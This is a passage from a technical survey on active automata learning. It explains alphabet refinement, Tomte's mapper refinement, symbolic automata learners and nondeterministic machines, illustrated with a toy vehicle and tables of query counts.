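1. Keep the mapper's boundaries and the hardware unchanged, and reset everything.
2. Send the recorded actions of one run again, with the same seed, starting state and batch size. Repeat this several times, then do the same for the other run.
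3. If the replays of one run disagree with each other, the cause is the system. (If their raw observations are identical and only the labels differ, it is the mapper.)
4. If each run reliably repeats its own answer, replay both with a common seed and starting state. If they still disagree, the cause is the abstraction. If they agree under either run's seed and starting state, the original difference came from the sampling or the start.

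For the vehicle, the inputs 2 and 2 always produce the outputs *far, far*, and the inputs 3 and 3 always produce *far, near*. The vehicle has no random seed and always starts at 10 m, so the abstraction must be causing the apparent nondeterminism.

The boundaries must stay fixed because refitting a mapper to data can move them. In *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), fitting the labels separately for each random seed moved the boundaries by up to 0.157 units.

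If the black box contains a neural controller, one should replay only the learner's inputs. Jiang and colleagues note that replaying a fixed list of the controller's actions removes the feedback between controller and simulator, which makes small differences grow. For the adaptive cruise control, one would replay the behaviour of the car ahead and let the network recompute the accelerations.

The rarer the variation, the more replays are needed to detect it. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) accepts a software task for training only if three runs of its tests give identical results. But if a system gives a second answer in two out of nine runs, all three runs will agree 48% of the time, and all ten runs in a set of ten will agree 8% of the time. A 95% chance of catching an answer that occurs in 1% of runs requires about 300 runs.

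Leftover state may not show up if every replay follows the same query, so it is worth varying what comes before each replay. *NetForge RL* (2026), which describes a simulated computer network for training cyber defence, checks for leftover state automatically. It reseeds every stateful component at each reset, compares a fingerprint of everything the simulator returns, and runs two copies alternately in one process to see whether they influence each other.

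The remedy depends on whether the abstraction or the concrete system causes the conflict. *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* (Howar, Steffen and Merten, 2011) describes a method that handles conflicts by refining the alphabet during learning, but the method requires the concrete system to be deterministic. If *fast, fast* produces two different outputs even when the mapper sends exactly 2 each time, splitting the cell can't help because the inputs are already identical. One then has to remove the variation from the simulator or use a learner that allows several outcomes for one symbol.

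## Splitting input symbols when answers conflict

If replays show that a conflict comes from the abstraction, the two actions need different symbols. *Automata Learning with Automated Alphabet Abstraction Refinement* describes an algorithm that splits the symbol during learning and keeps the answers it has already collected. (In compositional learning, "alphabet refinement" means something else: Henry, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning Through Alphabet Refinement*, use it for working out which symbols belong to which components and which ones the components share.)

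### From a counterexample to a witness

The algorithm starts with a coarse input alphabet, one representative per symbol, and a finite set of output labels that never changes. Each round has up to four steps:

1. The learner builds a hypothesis from queries that contain only representatives. If the system is deterministic, these queries can't conflict.
2. A testing tool looks for a counterexample, an input sequence for which the hypothesis predicts the wrong last output. This sequence may contain any concrete actions.
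3. The algorithm replaces every action in the counterexample with the representative of its symbol and sends the result to the system. If the last output stays the same, the hypothesis is wrong even for representatives, and the learner adds a state in the usual way.
4. If the last output changes, the alphabet is too coarse. The algorithm goes back to the original counterexample and replaces the actions one at a time, from left to right, until the output changes.

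Step 4 always finds such a point, because the first and last sequences in the series have different outputs. Suppose the output changes when the algorithm replaces the action c with its representative c′. Everything before c is then already a representative, and everything after it still comes from the counterexample. Call these two parts the prefix p and the suffix d, and write last(w) for the last output after the input sequence w. Then

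**last(p · c · d) ≠ last(p · c′ · d)**

Sometimes two actions with the same symbol, c and c′, lead to different outputs although the inputs before them (p) and after them (d) are identical. Howar and colleagues call such a combination a witness and write it (p, c | c′, d).

The witness splits only the cell that contains c and c′. To decide where another action a from this cell belongs, the algorithm sends p · a · d. If the last output is the same as with c, then a goes into a new cell with c as its representative. Otherwise, it stays with c′.

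A cell is therefore defined by experiments rather than by a range of numbers. *Inferring Automata with State-Local Alphabet Abstractions* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2013) arranges these experiments in a decision tree, with one query at each branch. This suits a black box, since nobody has to know in advance what distinguishes the actions, and a neural simulator, which is easy to reset. But an engineer can't read the cell's limits from a list of experiments, and classifying a single action from a controller may take several simulated runs.

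### A protocol with infinitely many messages

Howar and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on the receiving side of a simple protocol. Each incoming message has a sequence number and data. If the buffer is empty and the number has the expected parity (even at first), the receiver stores the data, outputs *ind* to signal new data, and switches the expected parity. The input *recv* passes the data on and triggers an acknowledgement, ack(0) or ack(1). The receiver's counter is an integer that grows without limit, so the receiver has infinitely many states as well as infinitely many inputs.

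The initial alphabet has only two symbols, *recv* and *msg*, and the representative of *msg* is a message with the number 0. The first hypothesis has three states. In it, the receiver accepts one message, passes it on, and never accepts another, because it is now waiting for an odd number and the learner only ever sends 0. A test with the numbers 72 and 73 contradicts this:

| Sequence sent | Outputs |
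|---|---|
| msg(72), recv, msg(73) | ind, ack(0), ind |
| msg(0), recv, msg(73) | ind, ack(0), ind |
| msg(0), recv, msg(0) | ind, ack(0), nothing |

Replacing 72 with 0 makes no difference, and *recv* is its own representative. Replacing 73 with 0 changes the last output, so the witness is

(msg(0) · recv, msg(73) | msg(0), ε)

with an empty suffix ε. It splits *msg* into *msg0*, which contains the even numbers, and *msg1*, which contains the odd ones. To classify a message with the number 501, the algorithm sends it after msg(0) and recv. The receiver accepts it, so it belongs to *msg1*. With the new symbol, the learner finds a fourth state, and the resulting machine matches the receiver for all sequence numbers. Nobody had to tell the algorithm about parity.

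Howar and colleagues also tried a prototype on the biometric passport, for which other researchers had tailored an alphabet by hand over several iterations. The prototype started from a far too coarse alphabet and arrived at the same result.

### Why the algorithm makes no unnecessary splits

An alphabet preserves determinism if any two concrete sequences with the same symbols produce the same output. Howar and colleagues assume a deterministic system and a perfect teacher, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists. They prove that if the algorithm stops, it has found the coarsest refinement of the initial alphabet that preserves determinism, and the learned machine predicts the system's output for every input sequence.

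The proof has two parts. First, suppose a witness separates the actions a and b, so that p · a · d and p · b · d have different last outputs. If an alphabet gave a and b the same symbol, both sequences would have the same input symbols, so the alphabet wouldn't preserve determinism. Any refinement that preserves determinism must therefore separate a and b.

Second, suppose the algorithm has stopped but two sequences with the same symbols still have different outputs. The hypothesis predicts one output for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them, and a perfect teacher would have returned that one as a counterexample.

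Every round adds a state or a symbol. If the final machine has |Q| states and |Σ| input symbols, there can be at most

|Q| + |Σ|

rounds, and the same number of equivalence queries. For the protocol this allows seven rounds, and the algorithm needed two. The number of membership queries is of the order of |Σ| · |Q|² + m · (|Q| + |Σ|), where m is the length of the longest counterexample. Unless the counterexamples are much longer than the number of states, this is the same order as for ordinary learning with the final alphabet.

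The algorithm never merges symbols, so it finds the coarsest refinement of the user's initial alphabet, which may have more symbols than necessary. Suppose the vehicle rounded each action to the nearest metre, with halves rounded up. It could then move only 0, 1, 2 or 3 m, and four symbols would be enough. But the initial alphabet puts 1.5 in *slow* and the other actions that move the vehicle 2 m in *fast*, so the algorithm would end with five symbols, one of them for the single number 1.5.

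A testing tool that draws random numbers would almost never try exactly 1.5, so it would probably miss the fifth symbol. Because practical testing tools are not perfect teachers, Howar and colleagues describe their method as neither sound nor complete in general, like automata learning itself.

### How Tomte refines a mapper with memory

This algorithm gives each action the same symbol whatever happened before. In the login system from the section on mappers, every name and password pair would then need its own symbol, because for any two pairs there is a registration after which the system answers them differently. Tomte, a tool by Aarts and colleagues, solves this by refining what the mapper stores.

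Tomte's mapper stores the first and last value of every parameter. For each parameter, a table lists the stored values that new values should be compared with. The mapper translates each new value into the position of its first match in the list, or into "no match". All lists start empty, so at first every login has the same symbol, whatever its parameter values.

As described earlier, Tomte repeats values only during testing. Suppose a test sends Register(5, 7) and Login(5, 7) and receives OK, although the hypothesis predicts NOK. Tomte then does the following:

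1. It replaces all repeated values that the table doesn't cover with new ones, which gives, for example, Login(8, 9). The answer is now NOK, so the abstraction is too coarse. (If the answer had stayed the same, Tomte would have passed the counterexample to the learner.)
2. It restores the sequence and replaces only one repeated value, such as the 5 in Login. The answer changes.
3. It restores that value and replaces the earlier 5, in Register. The answer changes again, which suggests that the system checks whether the two are equal.
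4. It adds the first registered name to the list for the name in Login and restarts the learner.

If the answer stays the same in step 2 or 3, Tomte keeps the new value and tries another repeated value. In the login system, a second refinement handles the password the same way the first handled the name. Aarts and colleagues report that the result has 7 input symbols, compared with 4 for their handwritten mapper and 164 for a table that contains every possible entry from the start.

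The internet-call protocol SIP also needed two refinements. In the test that had ended in success instead of an error, Tomte could replace one repeated number without changing the result. Replacing the number that a later message shared with the call invitation did change the result, so Tomte added a comparison between the numbers in those two messages. The final model has 14 states and took 1,153 learning queries and 101 testing queries, which ran in under four seconds.

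Tomte's refinement always ends, since the table has room for finitely many entries and the full table gives a deterministic abstraction. But this holds only because Tomte handles only equality tests. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this restriction, the system treats a sequence the same way after all its values are renamed, as long as different values keep different names. For example, a login works as well with 80 as with 5, if the user also registered with 80.

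The vehicle doesn't behave like this. The actions 2, 2 lead to *far, far*, but renaming 2 as 3 gives 3, 3, which lead to *far, near*. The second action equals the first in both sequences, so no list of remembered values can explain the difference.

Later tools have relaxed the restriction, but not enough to handle the vehicle. *Learning Register Automata with Fresh Value Generation* (Aarts, Fiterau-Brostean and colleagues, 2015) extended Tomte to systems that produce new values themselves, such as servers that issue passwords. *Learning Extended Finite State Machines* (Cassel, Howar and colleagues) allows transitions to test inequalities and simple sums, such as whether a sequence number is one higher than the last. However, the variables in these machines can only store copies of input values. The vehicle's distance depends on the sum of all earlier actions, so such a machine would need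 another variable for every step. Cassel and colleagues also warn that black-box methods can infer arithmetic conditions only with very great effort, if at all.

### Splitting the vehicle's symbols

The algorithm of Howar and colleagues doesn't depend on equality tests, so one can at least start it on the vehicle. Let *slow* (at most 1.5) have the representative 1 and *fast* (above 1.5) the representative 3. The learner first finds the ten-state machine for steps of 1 and 3 m. In this machine, *fast, fast* gives *far, near*. A test then sends 2.8 and 1.6:

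| Sequence sent | Distances | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8, 1.6 | 7.2, 5.6 | far, far |
| 3, 1.6 | 7, 5.4 | far, far |
| 3, 3 | 7, 4 | far, near |

The label changes when the algorithm replaces 1.6 with 3, so the witness is (3, 1.6 | 3, ε). After the prefix 3, the vehicle is at 7 m. From there, a *fast* action below 2 leaves it far, and one of 2 or more brings it near. The cell therefore splits at u = 2. Actions between 1.5 and 2 get a new symbol with representative 1.6, and those from 2 to 3 keep the old symbol and its representative, 3.

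With steps of 1, 1.6 and 3 m, the vehicle can stop at many more distances than before, and the minimal machine grows from ten states to 24. More counterexamples follow:

| Counterexample | Prefix of the witness | Actions separated | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, 1.6 | 3 | 1.6 and 3 | 2 |
| 1.6, 1.6, 1.9 | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.9 and 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1.9, 1.9, 1.4 | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.4 and 1 | 1.2 |

After three splits there are five symbols. The new boundaries have no physical meaning, unlike the thresholds at 5 m and 0 m. The first new boundary is at 2 because the prefix happened to take the vehicle to 7 m, which is 2 m from the 5 m threshold. If the representative of *fast* had been 2.9, the same kind of witness would have put the boundary at 2.1.

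### Why the splitting never ends

As noted earlier, for any two different actions, there is a distance from which they lead to different labels. The vehicle can always reach such a distance from its start at 10 m, so a witness always exists.

Let c and c′ be two actions between 0 and 3, with c smaller than c′. Choose other actions that add up to 5 − c′. This sum is at least 2 and less than 5, so two equal actions of (5 − c′)/2 are enough, and each is between 1 and 2.5. Send these two first, and then send either c′ or c:

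- With c′, the vehicle has moved exactly 5 m. It is 5 m from the obstacle, and the label is *near*.
- With c, it has moved 5 − (c′ − c) metres, which is less than 5. It is still more than 5 m from the obstacle, and the label is *far*.

The two sequences differ only in the last action, so they form a witness. To separate 2 from 2.001, for example, one sends 1.4995 twice, which takes the vehicle to 7.001 m. An action of 2.001 then gives *near*, and an action of 2 gives *far*.

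An alphabet that preserves determinism must therefore give every action its own symbol. There are infinitely many actions, so no finite refinement of the vehicle's input alphabet preserves determinism. With any finite alphabet, some cell contains two different actions. After the same prefix, the hypothesis predicts the same label for both and is wrong about one of them, so a perfect teacher would keep returning counterexamples forever.

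According to the theory of Howar and colleagues, a coarsest refinement that preserves determinism still exists. For the vehicle, this refinement makes every number a separate symbol, which the abstraction was meant to avoid.

Their definitions assume that one can list the inputs one after another, which is impossible for the real numbers between 0 and 3. But the same problem arises if the vehicle accepts only fractions, which one can list. The proof still works because (5 − c′)/2 is a fraction whenever c′ is.

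A mapper with memory doesn't obviously help either. Suppose it remembered the distance and named each action by its result, such as "go near" or "hit". From 6 m, actions 1 and 3 would both count as "go near", but they would leave distances of 5 m and 3 m. "Hit" is undefined at 5 m, because no action is longer than 3 m, but defined at 3 m. The learner would again get two answers to the same sequence.

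On a computer, the process must end. There are 1,077,936,129 32-bit floating-point numbers from 0 to 3, so the alphabet can have at most that many symbols. It may have fewer, because rounding can make different actions lead to the same result. This guarantee has little practical value, since the bound on rounds would then allow more than a billion equivalence queries.

A trained network that imitates the vehicle well would have the same problem. Actions that differ by much more than the network's prediction error would still lead to different labels, so splitting could continue at least down to the size of that error. Below that size, the new symbols would mostly reflect the network's mistakes. For example, if the network returns 5.001 m in one situation where the correct distance is 5 m, a witness could separate two actions that the real vehicle would respond to in the same way.

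### When refinement ends by itself

According to Howar and colleagues, the concrete system can have infinitely many inputs and states, as long as some finite alphabet makes it look like a finite deterministic machine. For real-valued actions, this means that most differences between them must not affect the system's behaviour. A gripper that closes whenever its command is positive needs only two symbols, and a vehicle that rounds its actions to whole metres needs four or five. The joint targets of ANYmal D probably resemble the original vehicle's actions more closely, because a slightly different target usually produces a slightly different movement.

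A finite set of concrete inputs also guarantees an end, but not a small alphabet. Isberner and colleagues ran the 2011 algorithm on several systems and compared it with L*, which used every concrete input as a symbol:

| System | Concrete inputs | Final symbols | Membership queries, L* | Membership queries, refinement | Equivalence queries, L* | Equivalence queries, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
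| Biometric passport | 264 | 10 | 348,744 | 2,052 | 1 | 14 |
| Country calling codes | 200 | 196 | 320,200 | 10,953 | 1 | 201 |
| Pots2 | 32 | 32 | 1,504,181 | 1,483,594 | 39 | 96 |
| BV10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 80,473,959 | 2,795,183 | 26 | 1,060 |

Refinement works very well on the passport because it treats most file numbers alike. BV10 is an artificial system with ten-bit inputs, and its states check different bits. Its final alphabet has one symbol for every input, so any two inputs must lead to different outputs somewhere, as any two of the vehicle's actions do. On another system, with only 57 inputs, the algorithm ran out of memory, although L* finished. Isberner and colleagues respond by giving each state its own alphabet, with its own boundaries between symbols.

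Refinement used fewer membership queries in all four cases but needed more equivalence queries. Each equivalence query stands for a round of testing, and on a neural simulator the tests may well take longer than the learning.

LearnLib now includes the method, so it is easy to try. Frohme, Howar and Steffen write in *LearnLib* that it can be combined with several learning algorithms, and they state the same condition, that it works "as long as such a finite partition exists". MVNRepository, a directory of Java software, lists a new release of this component in August 2026, whereas Frohme and colleagues date Tomte's last release to 2016. No published work seems to have used either tool on a neural simulator with real-valued actions.

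### When to stop it

If refinement won't end by itself, the simplest rule is to stop when the tests find no more counterexamples. The resulting alphabet then depends heavily on the tests. Each split turns an action from some test into a new representative, so a fixed set of tests can cause at most as many splits as it contains different actions. Running more tests usually produces a larger alphabet. If the tests contain only representatives, as in FalCAuN, no split will ever happen.

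A statistical rule at least makes the remaining error explicit. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses one with RALib, a tool that learns machines with stored values. It compares each hypothesis with the correct answers on 738 new random sequences, uses every disagreement as a counterexample, and stops once at least 95% of the answers agree. The number 738 comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

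n = ⌈ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²)⌉ = 738

With this many samples, the measured agreement is within five percentage points of the true agreement with at least 95% probability. A hypothesis that passes therefore probably has a true agreement of at least 90%. This applies to a single comparison, and a learner that tests many hypotheses has more chances for one to pass by luck. Keeping the same confidence over ten hypotheses requires 1,199 samples for each.

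We can roughly estimate where such a rule would stop for the vehicle by assuming that the cells are equally wide, each representative is in the middle of its cell, and each test draws actions uniformly between 0 and 3 until the vehicle hits the obstacle. With cells w metres wide, the labels would differ from the prediction in a fraction of about 0.7w of the runs. The 95% rule would therefore accept cells about 7 cm wide, which gives roughly 40 symbols. The vehicle could stop at about 280 distances, and the bound on membership queries would be above three million. The algorithm's own cells would be less regular, so the machine would probably be larger.

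Such a rule treats all disagreements alike. A model could pass a test that tolerates 5% disagreement even if it never predicted the single step of warning, because that step occurs in only about 4% of runs with four random *fast* actions.

A better starting point is the smallest difference between actions that matters physically. If the vehicle's motor is accurate only to 0.1 m, there is no reason to separate 2 m from 2.001 m. Refusing any split whose new representative would be within 0.1 m of an existing one limits the alphabet to 31 symbols. This minimum spacing should also be no smaller than the simulator's prediction error.

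The engineer can also refine only as far as a particular safety property requires. *Input-based Three-valued Abstraction Refinement* (2024) does this in model checking, where the system is not a black box. It splits an input when the property is still undecided, and in one worked example a single split was enough. Two of the vehicle properties discussed so far don't require any splits. The three-state machine already proves that *hit* never comes directly after *far*, and the representatives 1 and 3 refute the claim that *near* always appears at least twice before the first *hit*.

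For a neural simulator, it seems best to combine the last two rules by splitting a symbol only when a conflict affects the property, and never below the physical limit. Some conflicts will remain, and the engineer should record their witnesses. Each witness identifies a sequence for which the machine's prediction holds for the representative but not for every action with the same symbol.

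## Learning the boundaries between input symbols

The refinement algorithm of Howar and colleagues defines each cell by experiments and uses the same cells in every state. A symbolic automaton instead labels its transitions with predicates, which are conditions on the concrete input such as "u below 2", and each state can have its own predicates. The learner finds the predicates together with the states.

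In the vehicle, the boundary between *far* and *near* is at u = 2 when the distance is 7 m and at u = 1 when it is 6 m. One cut is enough to predict the next label at either distance alone, but a partition that serves both distances needs both cuts and therefore three symbols.

For an example with finitely many states, put the vehicle on a test rig. It starts 7 m from the obstacle, and after each step the rig moves it to a fixed distance, alternately 6 m and 7 m, whatever the action was. This system has two states and four transitions:

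| Distance | Output *far* | Output *near* | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | u below 2 | u at least 2 | 6 m |
| 6 m | u below 1 | u at least 1 | 7 m |

With the shared partition, it would have six transitions.

### Intervals over ordered inputs

*Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (Mens and Maler, 2015) extends L* to learn such automata when the inputs are ordered, as numbers are. Its automata accept or reject sequences instead of returning labels, and every predicate is an interval.

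When the learner discovers a state, it assumes that all inputs have the same effect there and tests only the smallest one. A counterexample then either reveals another state or shows that an interval is too wide, in which case the learner cuts the interval at the input from the counterexample. In one example, the inputs are real numbers from 0 up to 100. The system accepts the one-number sequence 0, so the first hypothesis wrongly accepts 50 as well. The learner adds a cut at 50 in the initial state. The next counterexample, 0 followed by 30, adds a cut at 30 in the state after 0 without changing the initial state. After six counterexamples, the automaton is correct.

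With the inputs restricted to the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the algorithm needed 17 queries to learn a language of this kind, while L* needed about 1,000. The algorithm makes on the order of mn equivalence queries and mn² membership queries, where n is the number of states and m is the largest number of intervals per state. Neither count depends on the number of possible inputs.

The cut at 50 is exact only because Mens and Maler assume a very helpful teacher, which returns a counterexample of minimal length and, among those, the one with the smallest inputs. If the teacher had returned 63, the learner would have put the cut at 63 and needed another counterexample to correct it. They admit this assumption isn't realistic, and suggest sampling randomly and tolerating slightly misplaced boundaries.

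Random tests find small errors slowly. If the learned boundary at 7 m is 2.1 instead of 2, a random action between 0 and 3 exposes the error with probability 1/30, so a 95% chance of finding it takes about 90 tries in that state. Bisection is much quicker. Once queries have shown that 1.9 gives *far* and 2.1 gives *near*, eight more locate the boundary to within a millimetre, provided there is only one boundary between them.

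### State-local alphabets

Isberner and colleagues applied the idea of separate partitions to unordered inputs. A global alphabet has to separate two inputs if any state treats them differently. In one example, the user picks a continent and then a country, and the system returns the country's dialling code. "Brazil" matters only after "South America", but a global alphabet still needs almost as many symbols as there are inputs.

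Counterexamples are harder to analyse with local alphabets, because an action's representative depends on the state, and the learner may be wrong about the state. The algorithm therefore goes through the counterexample from left to right. For each action, it replaces everything before that action with the selected prefix for the state the hypothesis has reached. It then makes two comparisons:

1. It replaces the action with its representative in that state. If the last output changes, the cell is too wide, and the algorithm splits it in that state only.
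2. If the output stays the same, it replaces the prefix and the representative with the selected prefix of the next state. If the last output changes now, the hypothesis has merged two different states, and the algorithm separates them.

These are the results for the systems discussed in the previous section. The local alphabet size is the number of symbols for the state that has the most.

| System | Symbols, global | Symbols, local | Membership queries, global | Membership queries, local | Equivalence queries, global | Equivalence queries, local |
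|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country calling codes | 196 | 55 | 10,953 | 2,600 | 201 | 204 |
| BV10 | 1,024 | 2 | 2,795,183 | 80,455 | 1,060 | 111 |
| Biometric passport | 10 | 6 | 2,052 | 2,966 | 14 | 24 |
| Pots2 | 32 | 7 | 1,483,594 | 234,289 | 96 | 2,840 |

BV10 benefits most because each of its states checks only one of the ten bits. On Pots2, the local version needed almost thirty times as many equivalence queries, and the running time rose from 16 to 59 minutes. These increases could be a serious drawback on a neural simulator.

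The algorithm still defines its cells by experiments. It can find that 1.9 and 2.1 belong to different cells at 7 m, but it doesn't produce the condition "u below 2".

### The algorithm for symbolic Mealy automata

An algorithm for neural simulators must support both readable predicates and more than two possible outputs. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* provides one that does, by extending Drews and D'Antoni's algorithm from *Learning Symbolic Automata*. The earlier algorithm learns automata that only accept or reject.

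Instead of giving every possible input a column in the table, the new algorithm keeps a finite set of concrete inputs that are enough to learn the machine, called the essential input characters. It works as follows:

1. It starts with one arbitrary action in the set.
2. It fills in an L* table in which every action in the set is a column and also extends every selected prefix. From this table, it builds an ordinary Mealy machine that covers only the actions in the set.
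3. In each state, it groups these actions by output and next state, and guesses a predicate for each group.
4. It submits the resulting symbolic machine to the teacher. If there is a counterexample, it adds the prefixes of the counterexample to the table and any new actions to the set, and returns to step 2.

The guess in step 3 comes from a partitioning function. For whole numbers, the paper's function puts each value in the same group as the nearest sample at or below it. Values below all the samples go in the smallest sample's group. If 2, 7 and 10 are in one group and 5 is in another, the first group's predicate covers 0 to 4 and everything from 7 up, and the second group's covers 5 and 6. The theory requires that the guess stay the same when new samples agree with it.

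Here is a run on the test rig, starting with action 0 and a teacher that returns the shortest and smallest counterexample:

| Counterexample | Essential actions | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | one state, always *far* |
| 2 | 0, 2 | one state, *near* from 2 up |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | two states, *near* from 2 up in one and from 1 up in the other |

The third hypothesis is correct. All states share the same set of essential actions, but the cuts differ between states. At 7 m, the actions 0 and 1 produce the same output and lead to the same next state, so the algorithm doesn't put a cut between them. The run takes three equivalence queries and just over 20 output queries, which are this algorithm's version of membership queries.

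Learning a machine with n states and k essential inputs takes at most n + k equivalence queries. Each hypothesis has the fewest states of any symbolic Mealy automaton that agrees with the table, so the final machine has as few states as possible, but its predicates may not be simple.

The proof that the algorithm stops assumes that a finite number of samples is enough to determine the correct predicates in each state, and that the teacher draws all its counterexamples from a fixed finite set of inputs. Intervals of whole numbers meet the first assumption whichever counterexamples the teacher picks, but intervals of real numbers may not. If the correct boundary is at 2, a teacher could return 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, and the learner would move its boundary closer each time without ever reaching 2.

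The paper tests the algorithm on two models from demonstrations of the engineering software Simulink:

| Model | Numbers per input | Essential inputs | Equivalence queries | Output queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars helicopter | 3, plus true-or-false values | 36 | 36 | 6,516 | 11 seconds |
| Gear system of an automatic transmission | 2 | 68 | 66 | 86,447 | 41 minutes |

Both models needed only about half as many output queries as the theoretical maximum. On randomly generated machines with n states and k essential inputs, the number of output queries was close to n · k². A machine with 80 states and 40 essential inputs, for example, took about 128,100. This matches the size of the table, which has roughly one row for each combination of a state and an essential input, and one column for each essential input. Doubling the number of essential inputs therefore roughly quadruples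 the number of output queries.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a black box. The teacher in the experiments had the correct symbolic machine, compared it exhaustively with each hypothesis, and built counterexamples only from essential inputs. The paper acknowledges that such a teacher is unrealistic and leaves black-box systems to future work. With a neural simulator, the counterexamples would have to come from random tests, and most of them would contain actions close to a boundary but not on it.

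### Which predicates can be learned

*Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem of unhelpful counterexamples for inputs that are single rational numbers. Its learner searches the Stern–Brocot tree, which contains every fraction exactly once. Adding the numerators and denominators of two neighbouring fractions gives a new fraction between them, so 1/1 and 2/1 give 3/2, and 3/2 and 2/1 give 5/3. A boundary at 1.8, or 9/5, is six steps from the root (0, 1, 2, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4, 9/5), whereas repeatedly halving the interval from 1 to 2 would never reach it exactly.

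The number of queries needed to find one predicate's boundaries grows in proportion to the number of bits needed to write them down, whichever counterexamples the teacher returns. The method takes on the order of n³ equivalence queries to learn a whole automaton of size n, including its predicates.

The boundaries are harder to find in a trained network because the learner also has to learn the network's error exactly. For example, if a small prediction error moves the boundary from 2 to 2.0013, the fraction becomes 20013/10000, which takes about 28 bits to write instead of one or two.

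Learning also becomes harder when each input contains several numbers. Drews and D'Antoni prove that if two classes of predicates are learnable, so is the class for pairs of their inputs, which allows inputs like the transmission's two numbers. Mens and Maler sketch a version for several numbers, which requires that if two inputs are in the same cell and one is larger in every number, everything between them is in that cell too. Their two-number example took 17 counterexamples, compared with six for the one-number example above. Hagedorn and colleagues leave extending their method to several numbers as an open problem.

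When each input consists of many numbers, efficient learning can be impossible. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2023) shows this for inputs made of k true-or-false values, using predicates that each hold for only one of the 2ᵏ combinations. The teacher can answer so that each query rules out only one combination, which forces the learner to ask at least 2ᵏ − 1 queries. An efficient learner for symbolic automata over these inputs could also learn such predicates efficiently, so no efficient learner for these automata exists. The paper shows that the same is true of boxes, which are predicates that give each number its own interval.

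With one threshold for each of the twelve joints of ANYmal D, this worst case takes 4,095 queries for a single predicate, which may still be practical on a simulator. For a controller that reads 45 numbers, it takes about 35 trillion queries. Predicates that depend on only a few of the numbers may be much easier to learn, but the learner starts with no information about which numbers matter.

A network's boundaries may also have a shape that boxes cannot match. Suppose a simulated robot with two wheels tips over when the sum of its two wheel commands exceeds 3. This boundary is a diagonal line, which a finite set of boxes can only approximate with a staircase, so a learner restricted to boxes would keep adding steps as counterexamples arrived. The adaptive cruise control has a similar problem, because whether the car ahead is too close depends on how the distance to it compares with the following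 car's speed times the desired time gap.

An engineer who knows the right combination of numbers can define it as a new input and learn a single threshold for it. But the boundaries of a trained network can bend in many places, and the output may also change in small separate regions. Bisection between two samples would miss any such region that does not lie between them. None of the papers that introduced these algorithms tested them on a neural simulator, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

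### Why local boundaries don't make the vehicle finite

Without the test rig, the vehicle's distance depends on all its earlier actions, and separate boundaries for each state no longer solve the problem. At 10 m, every action produces *far*, so predicting the next label requires no boundaries between actions. However, a symbolic automaton also has to predict later labels, and any two different first actions leave the vehicle at different distances. As the previous section showed, the same further actions can then produce different labels, so the two first actions must lead to different states and can't share a transition. This is true of every pair of first actions, so the initial state alone needs infinitely many transitions.

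All the algorithms in this section assume that the correct automaton has finitely many states. Mens and Maler explain that their automata can't store the exact value of an input, which affects later behavior only through the transition it triggers. In the vehicle, the distance depends on the exact value of every past action, so a symbolic learner would keep adding both boundaries and states.

Even when the number of states is finite, local boundaries don't always remove many transitions. If the vehicle rounds each action to the nearest metre, it has 11 states, one for each whole-metre distance from 10 m to 1 m and one for after a collision. A symbolic learner can find the cuts at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 without the unnecessary symbol for 1.5 that the refinement algorithm had because of its initial alphabet. But from 3 m or more, the four possible moves lead to four different states, so the machine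 has 38 transitions, compared with 44 for a global alphabet.

Local alphabets work best when most actions have the same effect in a given state, as on the test rig. A simulated robot is probably more like the original vehicle than the test rig. A finite model of the robot would then have to merge states that behave differently, so the same input could have more than one correct output.

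## Learners that accept several outcomes for one symbol

A machine can keep *fast* as one symbol and allow several outcomes for it, instead of splitting it until every sequence has only one outcome. The three-state machine from the section on mappers does this. After *far*, either symbol may produce *far* or *near*. To find such a machine, a learner has to send each sequence many times and record either which outcomes occur or how often each one occurs.

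### Recording a set of outputs

Learners of this kind usually look for an observably nondeterministic machine. Von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, define this as a machine in which the current state, the input and the output together determine the next state:

δ : Q × I × O → Q

The input alone may have several possible outputs, but once the output arrives, only one next state is possible.

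Suppose the vehicle's mapper can send any action in the cell. Each row of the L* table now belongs to a sequence of input-output pairs, because the outputs help to determine the state, and each entry is a set:

| Prefix | slow | fast |
|---|---|---|
| ε | far | far |
| slow/far | far | far |
| fast/far | far | far, near |

The third row differs from the first, so the learner adds a state. If it never misses an output, it finishes with 16 states. Each state represents one or more ranges of distances that fit the symbols and labels seen so far. After *fast/far*, for example, the vehicle is at least 7 m and less than 8.5 m from the obstacle. Only finitely many such ranges can occur, so a finite machine with only two input symbols can describe the vehicle, even though splitting its symbols would never have ended.

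This machine allows exactly the label sequences that the vehicle can produce, so the mapper's theorem applies. The machine proves that the vehicle can't hit anything in its first three steps, which the three-state machine can't show. However, it often can't predict which of two labels will come next.

### Merging states whose outputs belong to the same class

Allowing several outputs for one input doesn't always keep a machine small. *Learning Abstracted Non-deterministic Finite State Machines* (Pferscher and Aichernig, 2020) therefore merges states whose outputs differ only in ways the user considers unimportant. *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments* (Pferscher, 2023) explains the algorithm using a server that accepts connections from several clients.

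The only input symbol is *connect*, and the mapper chooses the client at random. A new client receives *ack*. If the client already has a connection, the server ends it and answers *closed*. The mapper counts the connections and changes this answer to *closed all* when the last one ends. Without *closed all*, the output *closed* could lead either to a state with connections or to a state with none, so the machine would not be observably nondeterministic.

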